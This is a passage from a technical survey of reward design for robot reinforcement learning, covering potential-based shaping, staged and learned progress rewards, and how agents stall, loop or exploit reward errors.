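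Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee an escape from a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would be better. Many methods for training robots adjust the policy in small steps along the policy gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest. Jeon and colleagues note that potential-based shaping leaves this gradient unchanged. A local optimum is therefore still a local optimum when shaping is added, and an agent that could calculate the gradient exactly would get no help from shaping. Real agents estimate the gradient from limited experience, and shaping can help them because an immediate reward can make the effect of an action easier to see.

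The theorem is about exact values, but a robot's neural network only approximates them. The network has to learn V(s) − Φ(s) instead of V(s). With a potential that jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the brick passes a height of 3 cm, this function may drop by 0.5 at that height. A network that smooths out the drop could misjudge nearby actions by more than the true difference between them. On the other hand, a potential can supply details that the network can't represent. Wiewiora suggests this as a possible advantage over starting estimates, which are hard to set in a network. For an agent that stores its estimates in a table, he recommends setting the starting values and leaving the reward alone.

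### Turning ordinary advice into a potential

Designers often have advice, such as "moving right or down is good", but don't know which potential would express it. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential. Their method learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each state and action while the agent trains, by treating the negated advice as a reward and estimating the return from it. Once Φ has settled, the difference γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the original advice on average, so the agent receives the intended advice in a form that looks potential-based. The researchers claimed that the best policy would stay the same if Φ started at 0.

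In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake. The shaping lowers the agent's Q-values by the current Φ(s, a), not by its initial value. Because this potential depends on the action, the shift differs between actions and can change their ranking. To correct this, the agent adds the current Φ(s, a) back before choosing an action.

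They tested both versions in a grid of four squares, with an adviser who rewarded every move away from the goal. The corrected method settled on the shortest route, but the original never did, even when the agent explored more at first. They then changed the adviser to one who rewarded moves towards the goal, and the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. With positive advice, Φ becomes increasingly negative. The correction adds the latest value of Φ, which is lower than the one that shaped the earlier rewards, so it discourages the moves that the adviser recommended. The original method had been fast because it came close to adding the advice directly to the reward, with the usual risks of doing so.

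Behboudian and colleagues' own method leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice, and at first chooses actions by combining the two. The weight of the advice falls after each attempt until it reaches zero. This agent recovered from bad advice in the small grid. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice in a grid of 400 squares and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. As in Skinner's training of animals, the help is temporary, and someone has to decide when to end it. The researchers tried several settings in the four-square grid and found that it was best to remove bad advice over 5 attempts and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose between these settings in advance.

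*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a narrower conversion, which turns curiosity bonuses and similar exploration rewards into a potential-based form that preserves the set of optimal policies. In two small simulated environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the method kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

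### Tests on robots

Most early tests used grids and other small problems, where researchers often found that potentials greatly speed up learning. Jeon and colleagues tried using them to train a simulated humanoid robot with ten leg joints to run and turn on command. All their agents received basic rewards, mainly for matching the commanded speed. One group also received direct rewards at every step for an upright body, a height of 0.6 m and symmetrical legs. For another group, the researchers used the same three measures as potentials. They trained each kind of agent ten times and compared them by the basic rewards alone.

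All three kinds reached similar performance. The agents with potentials learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, but the researchers call the gain in speed marginal. Their results also varied less between training runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for the basic rewards alone. The clearest difference was that the agents with potentials were far less sensitive to the weight of a single shaping reward, which the researchers varied from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With a large direct reward, the agents pursued the shaping measure at the expense of running. The reward for an upright body was the most harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

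The robot's height illustrates the difference. With the direct reward, the agents ran with their bodies at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the designers' guess of 0.6 m. With the potential-based reward, the average was 0.639 m, so the guess helped guide the agents without forcing them to match it.

The researchers left γ out of the shaping reward for these agents because they found that including it could make training unstable. They rewarded the plain difference in potential at each step, while the agents still learned with a discount factor of 0.99. This departs from the theorem's formula and gives up strict invariance, which the researchers accepted, and training became much faster and more stable. Tan and colleagues blame this same form of shaping for stagnation. By the rearrangement above, it adds a per-step reward of 1% of the potential, so its bias is a hundredth of what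 rewarding the potential directly would introduce. Running also has no final step at which the robot could lose all its progress, and the basic rewards continued throughout.

The size and sign of the potential also affect the reward at each step. With the formula from the theorem, a robot that stands still in a state with Φ = 100 receives a reward of −1 at every step, while one that stands still at Φ = −100 receives +1. Over an endless attempt, both amounts cancel as the theorem requires, but in the short run they can be larger than the reward for a small improvement. At Φ = 100, a step that raises the potential by 0.5 gives a reward of −0.505. Adding a constant to every potential keeps the differences between states the same, but it can change whether progress looks good or bad to an agent that has just begun to learn.

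Results from 2025 suggest larger gains in robotic manipulation. In simulation, Tan and colleagues' robots with shaping succeeded about as often as robots with only the task reward (81.0% compared with 79.9%), but they needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach 80% of their final success rate. On eight physical tasks, success rose from 68.0% to 95.2%. Both the learned estimate of progress and the potential-based form contributed to these gains, so only the test without the potential-based form isolates the effect of that form.

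In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learned a potential for each task from five demonstrations and used it to train a physical robot arm. The arm also started with its own demonstrations, 20 for the light bulb task and 5 for each of the others. The table gives the number of successes in 20 tests.

| Task | Task reward only, after 20 minutes | With shaping, after 20 minutes | Task reward only, after 60 minutes | With shaping, after 60 minutes |
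| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a box | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb and put it down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The shaping reward in these tests combined two potentials. Xu and colleagues argue that cancellation can make learning harder. An arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets nearly the same return as one that never touched it, so it is hard for the agent to learn that lifting was worthwhile. They therefore divide the ordinary potential into levels, record the highest level the arm has reached in the attempt, and add a second potential that depends on this record. The second potential never falls during an attempt, so a late mistake doesn't erase the credit for earlier stages. In two simulated tasks, training was unstable with the ordinary potential alone and stable when the second was added. The tests on the physical arm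 didn't include the ordinary potential alone, so they don't show how much the second potential contributed there.

Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same, again for attempts that never end. In such attempts, the arm slowly loses the locked credit, just as it loses credit while holding the brick. In an attempt of limited length, the designer has to choose whether the second potential drops to 0 at the end. If it does, the arm that dropped the object again gets the same total as the arm that never moved. The extra potential may still help, because the agent receives the credit early and loses it only at the end. If the potential doesn't drop to 0, the arm keeps what amounts to a one-time bonus for each level, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

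The researchers also describe a peg that jams halfway into its hole. The arm has to pull it back before trying again at a better angle, which lowers the potential. They conclude that the shaping discourages this recovery, but over the whole attempt it doesn't. If the arm backs up from Φ = 0.8 to 0.5 and then returns to 0.8, it loses 0.305 and later gains 0.292. The small difference is part of the penalty for any delay at a positive potential. But the loss comes first, and an agent that has never freed a jammed peg has no estimate yet of what follows.

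## Hand-written stage rewards that keep an agent moving

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, but robot engineers often write simpler rewards for reaching, grasping and placing. They then add a rule to discourage the agent from stalling or looping. Most of these rules come with no proof that finishing the task earns the most reward. Whether they work depends on details such as the reward the agent gets after the task is complete.

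### Paying more for every later stage

One common rule is that every state in a later stage earns more per step than any state in an earlier one. ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, includes a close relative of the Lego task. An arm has 50 steps to pick up a red cube, place it on a green one and let go. The reward function in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* has four levels, and the arm receives the lowest line of this table that applies:

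| Situation | Reward per step | Range | Range after division by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube not in the gripper | 2 × (1 − tanh(5d)) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Cube in the gripper | 4 + (1 − tanh(5D)) | 4 to 5 | 0.5 to 0.63 |
| Red cube on top of the green one | 6 + (u + s) / 2 | 6 to 7 | 0.75 to 0.88 |
| The same, with the cube still and released | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Here d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the red cube, and D is the distance from the red cube to its target position on the green cube. The fraction u measures how far the gripper is open, and is 1 once the arm has let go. The value s rises to 1 as the red cube comes to rest. The agent trains on the values in the last column.

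This design avoids two of the Lego failures. The second line depends on whether the gripper holds the cube, not on the cube's height, so flipping the cube earns nothing extra. The arm also keeps earning at least 4 while it lowers the cube, so there is no stretch without reward before the cube counts as stacked. But any grip earns the 4, including one that makes stacking harder.

Another simulator, robosuite, calculates a reward for each stage and gives the agent the highest one. In its stacking task, reaching and grasping together earn up to 0.5, lifting and aligning earn 1 to 1.5, and a finished stack earns 2. Stage rewards can also encourage a robot to let go of an object. In a task where one arm passes a hammer to the other, the robot earns 1.5 while both arms grip the hammer and 2 when only the second arm does, so it earns more by releasing the hammer with the first arm.

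As in the earlier holding examples, the order alone doesn't guarantee that finishing pays. Suppose the ManiSkill arm has the red cube in place with 30 steps left but is still holding it. The cube is 4 cm wide and the gripper opens to 8 cm, so u is 0.5 and the arm earns 6.75 / 8, or about 0.84 per step. Without discounting, the remaining steps are worth:

| What the arm does | Success keeps earning 1 per step | Success ends the attempt with a single 1 |
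| --- | --- | --- |
| Lets go at once | 30 | 1 |
| Keeps holding | 25.3 | 25.3 |

ManiSkill lets designers choose whether success ends an attempt. Its *Setup* page recommends letting attempts continue after success when evaluating a policy, but designers can train with either setting. In robosuite, attempts last a fixed number of steps, so the agent keeps earning the top reward for a finished stack.

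A designer who wants attempts to end at success can make the final reward larger. With 30 steps left and γ = 0.99, the final reward would have to exceed 22. The training program can also add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received if the attempt had continued. A third option is to penalize each step before success. In the pushing task of *AnyBody* (2025), a set of tests for robots with different bodies, success ends the attempt with a single reward of 1, but the agent loses reward at every step in proportion to the object's distance from the goal. The agent therefore gains nothing by hovering just short of the goal. As with a constant time penalty, this is safe only if the agent can't end the attempt early by failing.

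The size of the gaps between reward levels matters as well as their order. If the ManiSkill arm lets go and the cube rolls out of reach, the arm earns close to nothing for the rest of the attempt. Letting go is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 84% of the time, even when the arm keeps earning reward after it succeeds. In the earlier example, where holding earned 0.25 and stacking earned 1, the threshold was 25%. Generous rewards for the late stages help an agent find its way to the goal, but they also make it less likely to attempt a risky last step.

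*RDA* (2026), which presents a system that designs rewards automatically, describes an agent that stopped before finishing its task. The agent had to push a box to a goal, with separate rewards for pushing, moving the box in the right direction and stopping near the goal. It slowed down correctly as the box approached the goal, and the reward for stopping there rose from 0.053 to 0.320 in 15 steps. But the agent then stayed crouched against the box, which never came within 0.1 m of the goal, the distance required for success.

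Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a robot arm, shows how much the details of a reward can matter. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) compares Meta-World's original rewards with a later set. The original designers wrote one reward for a fixed sequence of movements, such as lowering the open gripper over an object, closing it and lifting the object over any wall. They adapted this reward to other tasks by removing steps. For some tasks, an agent trained on the adapted reward could not have reached a high success rate, however long it trained.

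The later rewards score each condition, such as having the object in the gripper, from just above 0 to 1. They mostly combine two scores a and b with this formula:

ab / (a + b − ab)

The combined score is never higher than the lower of the two scores. If the grip scores 0.1 and the object's position scores 0.9, the combined score is about 0.1, so a good position earns little without a good grip. If one score is 1, the combined score equals the other, so a condition the arm already meets no longer affects the reward. After 20 million steps with these rewards, PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% in at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

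McLean and colleagues also trained single agents on ten tasks at once. With the later rewards, the success rates of three methods rose from 71.4% to 84.9%, from 61.4% to 83.2% and from 26.2% to 73.6%. The researchers attribute the gain to the similar scale of the later rewards, which all have a maximum of 10 per step, while the original reward for picking up and placing an object reached about 1,200. A similar scale probably makes it easier for one network to estimate the values of several tasks, so better stage rewards may not be the main reason for the gain.

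### Remembering which stages are complete

An ordered reward depends only on the current state, so an arm that drops a brick and lifts it again receives the lifting reward a second time. A reward machine adds memory. It is a small diagram of stages connected by arrows, each with a reward. After every action, detectors check simple facts, such as whether the gripper holds a brick, and these facts determine which arrow the machine follows.

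For the Lego task, a designer could draw arrows from the start to "reached", then to "lifted" and then to "stacked", with rewards of 0.125, 0.25 and 1. If no arrows lead back, the agent can earn each reward only once, so it gains nothing more by looping or holding. The agent also receives the machine's current stage as an input. However, an arm that drops the brick gets no reward for picking it up again, so it has no guidance until it has learned that a second try can lead to stacking.

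A machine can instead move back a stage when progress is lost, and charge for it. Camacho, Varley and colleagues, in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, built machines of this kind from demonstrations, for a simulated arm that saw its table from above. They used a potential of γⁿ, where n is the number of stages left. With γ = 0.7, two blocks on the table have a potential of 0.49, one block in the gripper has 0.7 and a finished stack has 1. The rewards follow from the usual formula:

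| Action | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Pick up a block | 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0 |
| Waste a move with both blocks on the table | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147 |
| Put the block back on the table | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.7 = −0.357 |

The best action always earns 0 and every mistake has a cost, so this is potential-based shaping, not a series of one-time bonuses.

The benefit was largest in a task with three blocks that each belonged in its own bin. Camacho and colleagues report that in long tasks the machine cut training to about a sixth of the steps needed with the same rewards but without the stage as an input. Their detailed figures for the three-block task are 2,000 steps with the stage and 10,000 without it, which is a fifth. An agent that knew the stage but received only the task reward never learned a good policy, so the gain required both the stage input and the stage rewards.

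A simpler test showed why knowing the stage helped. The arm had to stack one of two identical red blocks on the other. When it held one, the camera image showed one red block on the table instead of two, and the agent had to infer from this that it should place instead of pick. An agent with only the shaping rewards often failed to do so. With both blocks on the table, its estimates for picking and placing differed by 0.017, although the true difference was 0.147. With the stage as an input, the difference was 0.131. The researchers then made the blocks change colour whenever the gripper held one. The agent without the stage input learned as well as the agent with it, because it could see which stage it was in.

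The timing of a one-time reward matters too. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), a team of agents received a reward the first time each of them crossed each of two lasers. Delaying this reward by up to four steps led to worse policies, and longer delays did more harm, even though the number of rewards stayed the same.

Reward machines are only as reliable as their detectors. If the detector for "lifted" checks the height of the brick's underside, the machine will reward the agent for flipping the brick, though only once.

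### Withholding reward when progress is undone

A designer can also discourage loops without a full record of completed stages. In *Good Robot!*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to build stacks and rows of four blocks. The arm could push, grasp or place blocks. At first it received a reward of 1 for each successful grasp or placement and 0.1 for each successful push. With these rewards, it completed only 13% of its stacks and rows. In one training run, the arm kept picking up the same block and putting it back in the same spot. Its grasps succeeded 99% of the time, but it never completed the task.

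The researchers then gave the arm no reward for any action that lowered the stack or shortened the row. They compare this to hiding a treat when a dog jumps at it, but not punishing the dog. The completion rate rose to 94%, and then to 97% when they also multiplied each reward by the fraction of the task already complete.

The improvement is large, but the rule had a second part. During training, the researchers also reset the scene whenever the arm undid its progress. To separate the two effects, suppose the arm has stacked three of the four blocks and a finished stack ends the attempt. At the paper's discount factor of 0.65, its options are worth:

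| Behaviour | Original reward | Nothing for undone progress, without a reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the last block | 1 + 0.65 = 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Take the top block off and put it back, forever | 1 / (1 − 0.65) = 2.86 | 0.65 / (1 − 0.65²) = 1.13 |

Here, withholding the reward is enough to make finishing the better choice. At γ = 0.99, however, the endless loop would still return about 50, compared with 1.99 for finishing, because the arm would still be rewarded each time it put the block back. The reset eliminates this advantage because the arm can never put the block back. Potential-based shaping would eliminate it without a reset by penalizing the arm for removing the block.

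The size of the smallest reward also mattered. Pushing is easy to repeat and doesn't build anything, and when the reward for it was raised from 0.1 to 1, the success rate of a later version fell from 99% to 27%.

Agents trained in simulation completed every stacking trial on a physical robot. But the rule doesn't reward useful steps backwards, such as removing a crooked block before the stack falls, and resetting the scene gives the arm little practice at repairs. Hundt and colleagues say the main limitation is that the method still needs intermediate rewards.

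### Fading the stage rewards

A designer can make the early rewards temporary, as Skinner did when training animals. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) trained an arm to reach for an object and lift it, at first using dense rewards based on a trained model's position estimates. After a set number of attempts, the arm received a reward only for completing the task or, for lifting, part of it, so errors in the estimated positions no longer affected the reward at every step.

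A fixed schedule can remove the help too early or too late. Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, tie it to the agent's performance instead. Their shaping reward comes from a model that interprets images and text, and they multiply it by a weight ρ:

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min) × (1 − P)

P measures how well the agent is doing, from 0 to 1. It is the higher of two values: the recent success rate and a measure of how often recent steps brought the agent closer to the goal. If ρ_min is 0.1 and ρ_max is 0.5, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.14 when P reaches 0.9, and it rises again if performance drops.

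The agent also receives the shaping reward only while the task is unsolved. Its task reward is −1 at each unsolved step and 1 on success, and the shaping reward is at most 1 before it is multiplied by the weight ρ. An unsolved step therefore earns at most −1 + ρ, which is always negative, so the agent can't gain by staying near the goal without solving the task.

Fading can fail if the stage rewards are large enough to cause stalling. In the earlier example, holding a brick forever was worth 25 to the arm, and stacking it was worth only 1. Suppose the designer multiplies the holding reward by a weight w that falls as the arm succeeds more often. Stacking becomes the better choice only when w falls below 0.04. If the arm never stacks, its success rate stays at 0 and w never falls. A fixed schedule would eventually lower w below 0.04, but by then the arm may have stopped exploring.

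Across ten Meta-World tasks with fixed goals, the method succeeded in 80% of tests, compared with 37% for a standard algorithm that used only the task reward. Most of this difference may come from the shaping itself. In a separate comparison on a few tasks, the full method beat every version missing one of its reward components, including the fading, by at least 19%.

### Learning the stages as separate tasks

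All the designs so far add the stage rewards to the task reward, so an agent can always give up some of one to get more of the other. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) keep the rewards separate. Their agent learns several tasks at once, each with its own sparse reward and policy. In the brick example, one policy would learn to reach, another to lift and a third to stack.

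All the policies learn from the same experience. If the arm lifts the brick while the reaching policy is in control, the lifting policy can still learn from that step. For this to work, *What, not how* (2020) explains, the program must be able to calculate every reward for any state and action. A scheduler decides which policy controls the arm next and learns which sequences of policies lead to the main reward.

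Suppose each attempt has two halves, and the scheduler picks one of the three policies at random for each half. Once the arm can lift reliably, it will lift and then try to stack in one attempt out of nine. If one in 100 of those succeeds by chance, the first stack takes about 900 attempts, compared with a million in the earlier calculation for random movement. A scheduler that has learned to prefer this sequence would need fewer.

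The stacking policy gets no reward for holding the brick, so it has no reason to stall or loop. A faulty lifting reward also does less damage. If the lifting policy learns to flip the brick, the designer wastes the time spent training it, but the stacking policy still gets no reward for flipping. The main drawback is that the other tasks take up practice time, and the designer still has to choose tasks that help with stacking. If the lifting policy grips the brick badly, the stacking policy will keep starting from positions that make stacking difficult.

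Riedmiller and colleagues report that the method learned complex manipulation behaviours from scratch. *What, not how* applies the method to an insertion task and notes that simple auxiliary rewards are easy to obtain on a real robot.

### The case for dropping stage rewards

A designer can avoid all these complications by rewarding only the outcome. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, argue for an especially simple version, in which the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. If it takes n steps, its return is

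−(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

which at γ = 0.99 equals −100 + 100 × 0.99ⁿ. A single reward of 99 on arrival would give 100 × 0.99ⁿ, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same way. The agent can't escape the cost by running out of time, because after a time-out the arm starts again with the same goal, and the agent pays an extra penalty for the reset.

Vasan and colleagues compared this reward with two others on a simulated two-joint arm that had to move its fingertip to a target. The first alternative gave 1 for each step inside the target and 0 for each step outside it. The second also gave 1 for each step inside, but subtracted the distance to the target at each step outside. They trained 30 agents with each reward, for both a large and a small target.

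The distance-reward agents learned fastest, and the constant-cost agents learned slowest and least steadily. But once trained, the constant-cost agents reached the large target about three times as fast and the small target about twice as fast. They also stayed inside the target longer. Even when the researchers scored all the policies by the distance reward, the constant-cost agents did about as well on the large target and better on the small one.

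This last result suggests that the distance reward didn't make poor behaviour optimal. Better behaviour earned more under that reward too, but the agents trained on it hadn't found that behaviour. However, the constant penalty ended only when the fingertip was almost still inside the target. The other rewards had no such condition, so some of the extra time on target may come from a stricter definition of success.

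The method also worked on four physical robots, which learned from camera images to reach or approach a target after 1.1 to 4.4 hours of movement. On the two robot arms, policies trained with a constant cost were only slightly faster than those trained with a dense reward, but they stayed on target longer.

All of this depends on the agent reaching the goal by chance before it has learned anything. Vasan and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10 successes in 20,000 steps of random movement. One arm averaged about 13 successes when each attempt was limited to 3 or 6 seconds, but only 7.8 when the limit was 30 seconds. A longer attempt gives the arm more time to find the goal, but also more time to get stuck in an unhelpful position.

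### Why long tasks are different

Ten successes in 20,000 steps is one every 2,000 steps. The brick-stacking arm with a one in a million chance per attempt would succeed about once every 150 million steps, which is 75,000 times too rarely. Adjusting the time limit won't make up that difference.

Results on longer tasks fit this calculation. When Hundt and colleagues rewarded their arm only at the end of an attempt, it built some stacks of two or three blocks, but no stack of four in 20,000 actions. They expected it to succeed eventually, with orders of magnitude more training. In the 2026 tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, the algorithm with only the task reward closed a drawer in every test and opened a window in 80% of tests. It never pushed an object to a fixed goal, picked up and placed an object, or inserted a peg. Their own method solved the pushing task but also scored 0 on the other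 two.

The hand-written Meta-World rewards look much better by comparison. PPO reached about 90% with them in at least 45 of 50 tasks, though the two studies used different algorithms and amounts of training, so this isn't a direct test. Simulator designers still provide dense rewards, and ManiSkill supplies them for all 50 tasks in its standard benchmark.

Sparse rewards have become more practical for long tasks when the agent doesn't have to start from nothing. In 2026, Choi and colleagues' agents learned to stack from a success reward alone, starting partway through a demonstration. RLinf's *RL with IsaacLab*, a guide to training robot models, describes a task in which an arm stacks three blocks in a set order for a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. RLinf's example configuration trains GR00T, a robot model that has already learned from demonstrations. Such a model may succeed often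 enough to learn from the final reward, while an arm moving at random would not.

Even a pretrained model can benefit from denser rewards. *Dejavu* (2025) improved an existing robot policy by rewarding it at each step when its situation resembled one from past experience. Average success fell when the researchers kept only the reward for success. With the dense reward, the robot could find a pose that looked right and vibrate in place, so the researchers also rewarded movement toward the next remembered image and penalised idling. Without these additions, the robot succeeded about as often but took noticeably longer.

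## Progress rewards learned from video

A hand-written reward needs numbers such as the height of a brick or the distance from the gripper to a cube. A simulator supplies these exactly, but a physical robot often has little more than its cameras and the angles of its joints. Some stages are hard to express in numbers even in a simulator. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of folding a cloth and pouring a liquid, where a rule would have to evaluate the positions of many particles.

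Researchers have therefore turned to progress reward models, networks trained to estimate from images how far a robot has got with a task. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them from early networks that learned how close a state was to the goal to recent systems based on vision-language models, which process both images and text. A common way to build one is to record successful demonstrations, cut each into stages, and label every frame by its position in time. If grasping lasts from frame 40 to frame 80, frame 50 gets the label "grasping, 25% complete". The network then learns to predict these labels from the images, so nobody has to write a formula for a good grasp.

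### Learning the reward between the stages

An earlier method left the stage checks to the designer and learned the rest. In ManiSkill, the hand-written reward for opening a cabinet door takes more than 100 lines of code. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, replaced it with two yes-or-no checks, for whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough. For each stage k, they trained a classifier to tell attempts that got past the stage from attempts that didn't. The reward in stage k is

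R = k + ⅓ × tanh(classifier's score)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward is between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. The reward is always higher in a later stage, and within a stage it is higher in states that resemble those from attempts that got further.

Many imitation methods also use a classifier as a reward, but train it to tell the agent's attempts from an expert's. As the agent improves, the classifier can no longer tell them apart and stops being a useful reward. Mu and colleagues' classifiers separate successes from failures, which stay different, so they could reuse the finished rewards to train new agents. For picking and placing, they learned the reward with 74 objects and reused it with 1,600 others. In two of three families of tasks, the new agents did about as well as agents with hand-written rewards. The stages were essential, because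 a reward learned with only one stage failed to train new agents.

For comparison, the researchers tested a reward learned only from recordings. Agents trained on it never succeeded. They reached states that weren't in the recordings, where the network's scores were wrong, and learned to exploit the errors. DrS reduces this problem because its classifiers also learn from the agent's own attempts. A progress model trained on video in advance doesn't get this correction unless someone adds it.

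### Stages and progress from thirty demonstrations

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the stage checks as well. A vision-language model receives the task description and frames from each demonstration, and returns the first and last frame of each stage. One network learns from these labels to recognise the current stage from a short run of images. Another estimates progress within the stage, from 0 at its first frame to 1 at its last. With K stages, numbered from k = 0, the reward at each step is

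k/K + progress/K

or 1 once the task is complete. Halfway through the second of four stages, the agent receives 1/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.375. Like the ordered stage rewards in ManiSkill, this one leaves little to gain by finishing: an arm that hovers 90% of the way through the last stage already receives 0.975 per step.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models for 14 simulated tasks with 30 demonstrations each, then trained agents from scratch. The table gives success rates for three of the tasks.

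| Reward | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from video | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
| Written by hand | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Only for success | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The learned reward matched the hand-written one for pulling and pushing, but not for picking up, the only one of the three tasks that requires grasping. In separate tests on opening a window and pressing a button, the researchers removed one part of the reward at a time. Agents learned later and less consistently without the progress estimates, and their final success rate was lower without the stages.

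### What the images leave out

Time-based progress labels increase with every second of video, even when the demonstrator pauses. If the demonstrator spends half of an insertion lining up the peg, the network learns that a lined-up peg is about halfway inserted. Cutting the video into stages limits the error because each stage starts and ends at a fixed value, but the problem remains within each stage.

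Successful demonstrations also contain few setbacks, so the network has few examples of falling progress to learn from. Yang and colleagues added some by playing parts of the videos backwards. But a grasp played backwards shows a careful release, which looks quite different from an object slipping out of the gripper.

A network can also give a high score to a scene unlike anything in its training data. Yang and colleagues used two out-of-distribution gates, which lower the reward for such scenes. The first uses a network trained to reconstruct familiar images, and resets the stage to 0 if the network reconstructs the current images badly. The second measures how far the image's features are from those in the demonstrations. As this distance grows, the reward depends more on the progress label of the most similar demonstration frame, and beyond a threshold the progress estimate becomes 0.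 The researchers didn't train agents without the gates, so it is unclear how much the gates contribute. With the gates, a good approach that no demonstrator used can score as badly as a mistake.

The gripper takes up only a small part of the picture, so fingers that have closed just beside an object look much like fingers holding it. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to check for a stable grasp before the stage can advance. When they removed this check, the reward advanced to the next stage too early, and the arm often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. This is another case of false completion, in a reward based on images rather than on the height of a brick.

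Another remedy is to train the model on failures. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) produced failures in a simulator. They shifted the target of a grasp so that the fingers closed on air, switched off collision avoidance, or twisted the arm's movements so that it dropped the object. Automatic checks discarded episodes in which the change hadn't caused the intended failure, for instance because the shifted grasp still caught the object. The progress labels rise until the mistake and then fall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the finished model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.131 when the training data contained no failures.

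Finally, one image can't show what happened earlier. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, had a physical robot push a block with four holes onto four pegs, four times in a row. The scene looks nearly the same after every insertion, so a model that sees only the current image can't count them. Their model also receives earlier frames from the same attempt. In addition, they edited images of successful demonstrations to show failures such as an empty gripper, the wrong object, or an object that the robot hasn't released. They then trained policies with each combination:

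| Progress model | Success on three simulated tasks | Insertions by the physical robot, out of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither addition | 72.2% | 46 |
| Earlier frames | 75.1% | 67 |
| Edited failures | 80.6% | 50 |
| Both | 86.8% | 71 |

Edited failures helped more in the simulated tasks, and earlier frames helped more with the repeated insertions. Without a progress model, a robot rewarded only for each insertion completed 48 insertions, although it had 300 practice attempts instead of 200. So the progress model without earlier frames did no better than a simple reward per insertion. In simulation, a reward for success alone reached 85.8%, but it took more than three times as much training.

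### Robo-Dopamine: one model for many tasks

In Robo-Dopamine, whose potential-based reward was described earlier, Tan and colleagues aim for a progress model that works for many tasks. They trained the model on more than 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people, covering over 350 everyday tasks. People marked the key frames, and the progress labels rise in equal steps between them.

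The model scores the change between two moments rather than a single moment. If the robot has advanced, the score is the share of the remaining distance it covered. If it has slipped back, the score is negative, and its size is the share of earlier progress lost. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of the remaining 0.4 and scores +0.5, while falling from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the earlier progress and scores −0.5. Since no change can exceed what is left to gain or lose, the running estimate of progress stays between 0 and 1.

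Small errors still build up over a long attempt, so Tan and colleagues average three estimates of progress. These compare the current moment with the previous one, the start, and an image of the goal. Using only one estimate reduced success on three physical tasks from 85.0% to between 62.5% and 70.0%. The model also needs one demonstration of each new task. Without it, success fell to 63.2%, and the model sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalised good ones.

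An optional safeguard uses disagreement between the estimates as a warning. The estimate from the start and the one from the goal tend to agree in familiar scenes and diverge in unfamiliar ones. The size of each update to the robot's progress is multiplied by

w = exp(−αd²)

where d is the difference between the two estimates divided by their average, and α sets how strict the check is. With α = 1, estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 give w = 0.97, so the update goes through almost in full. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 give w = 0.24. The main ablations leave this check out, so they don't show what it adds. Both estimates also come from the same network, which can be wrong in the same way twice.

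Tan and colleagues report that policies went from near zero to 95% success in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of robot time. In the detailed results, however, 150 is the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate, which would be about 76%. Robots rewarded only for success needed 183 attempts to reach 80% of their final rate, but that rate was lower, so they had reached only about 54% success.

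Although the shaping reward is potential-based, errors in the progress estimate can still do harm because the task reward also depends on that estimate. The robot receives the task reward when its estimated progress reaches 0.95, which lets it practise without a person watching. If the network overestimates progress, a policy can therefore collect the task reward without completing the task. A separate test of success would protect against this.

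### Scoring mistakes and recovery

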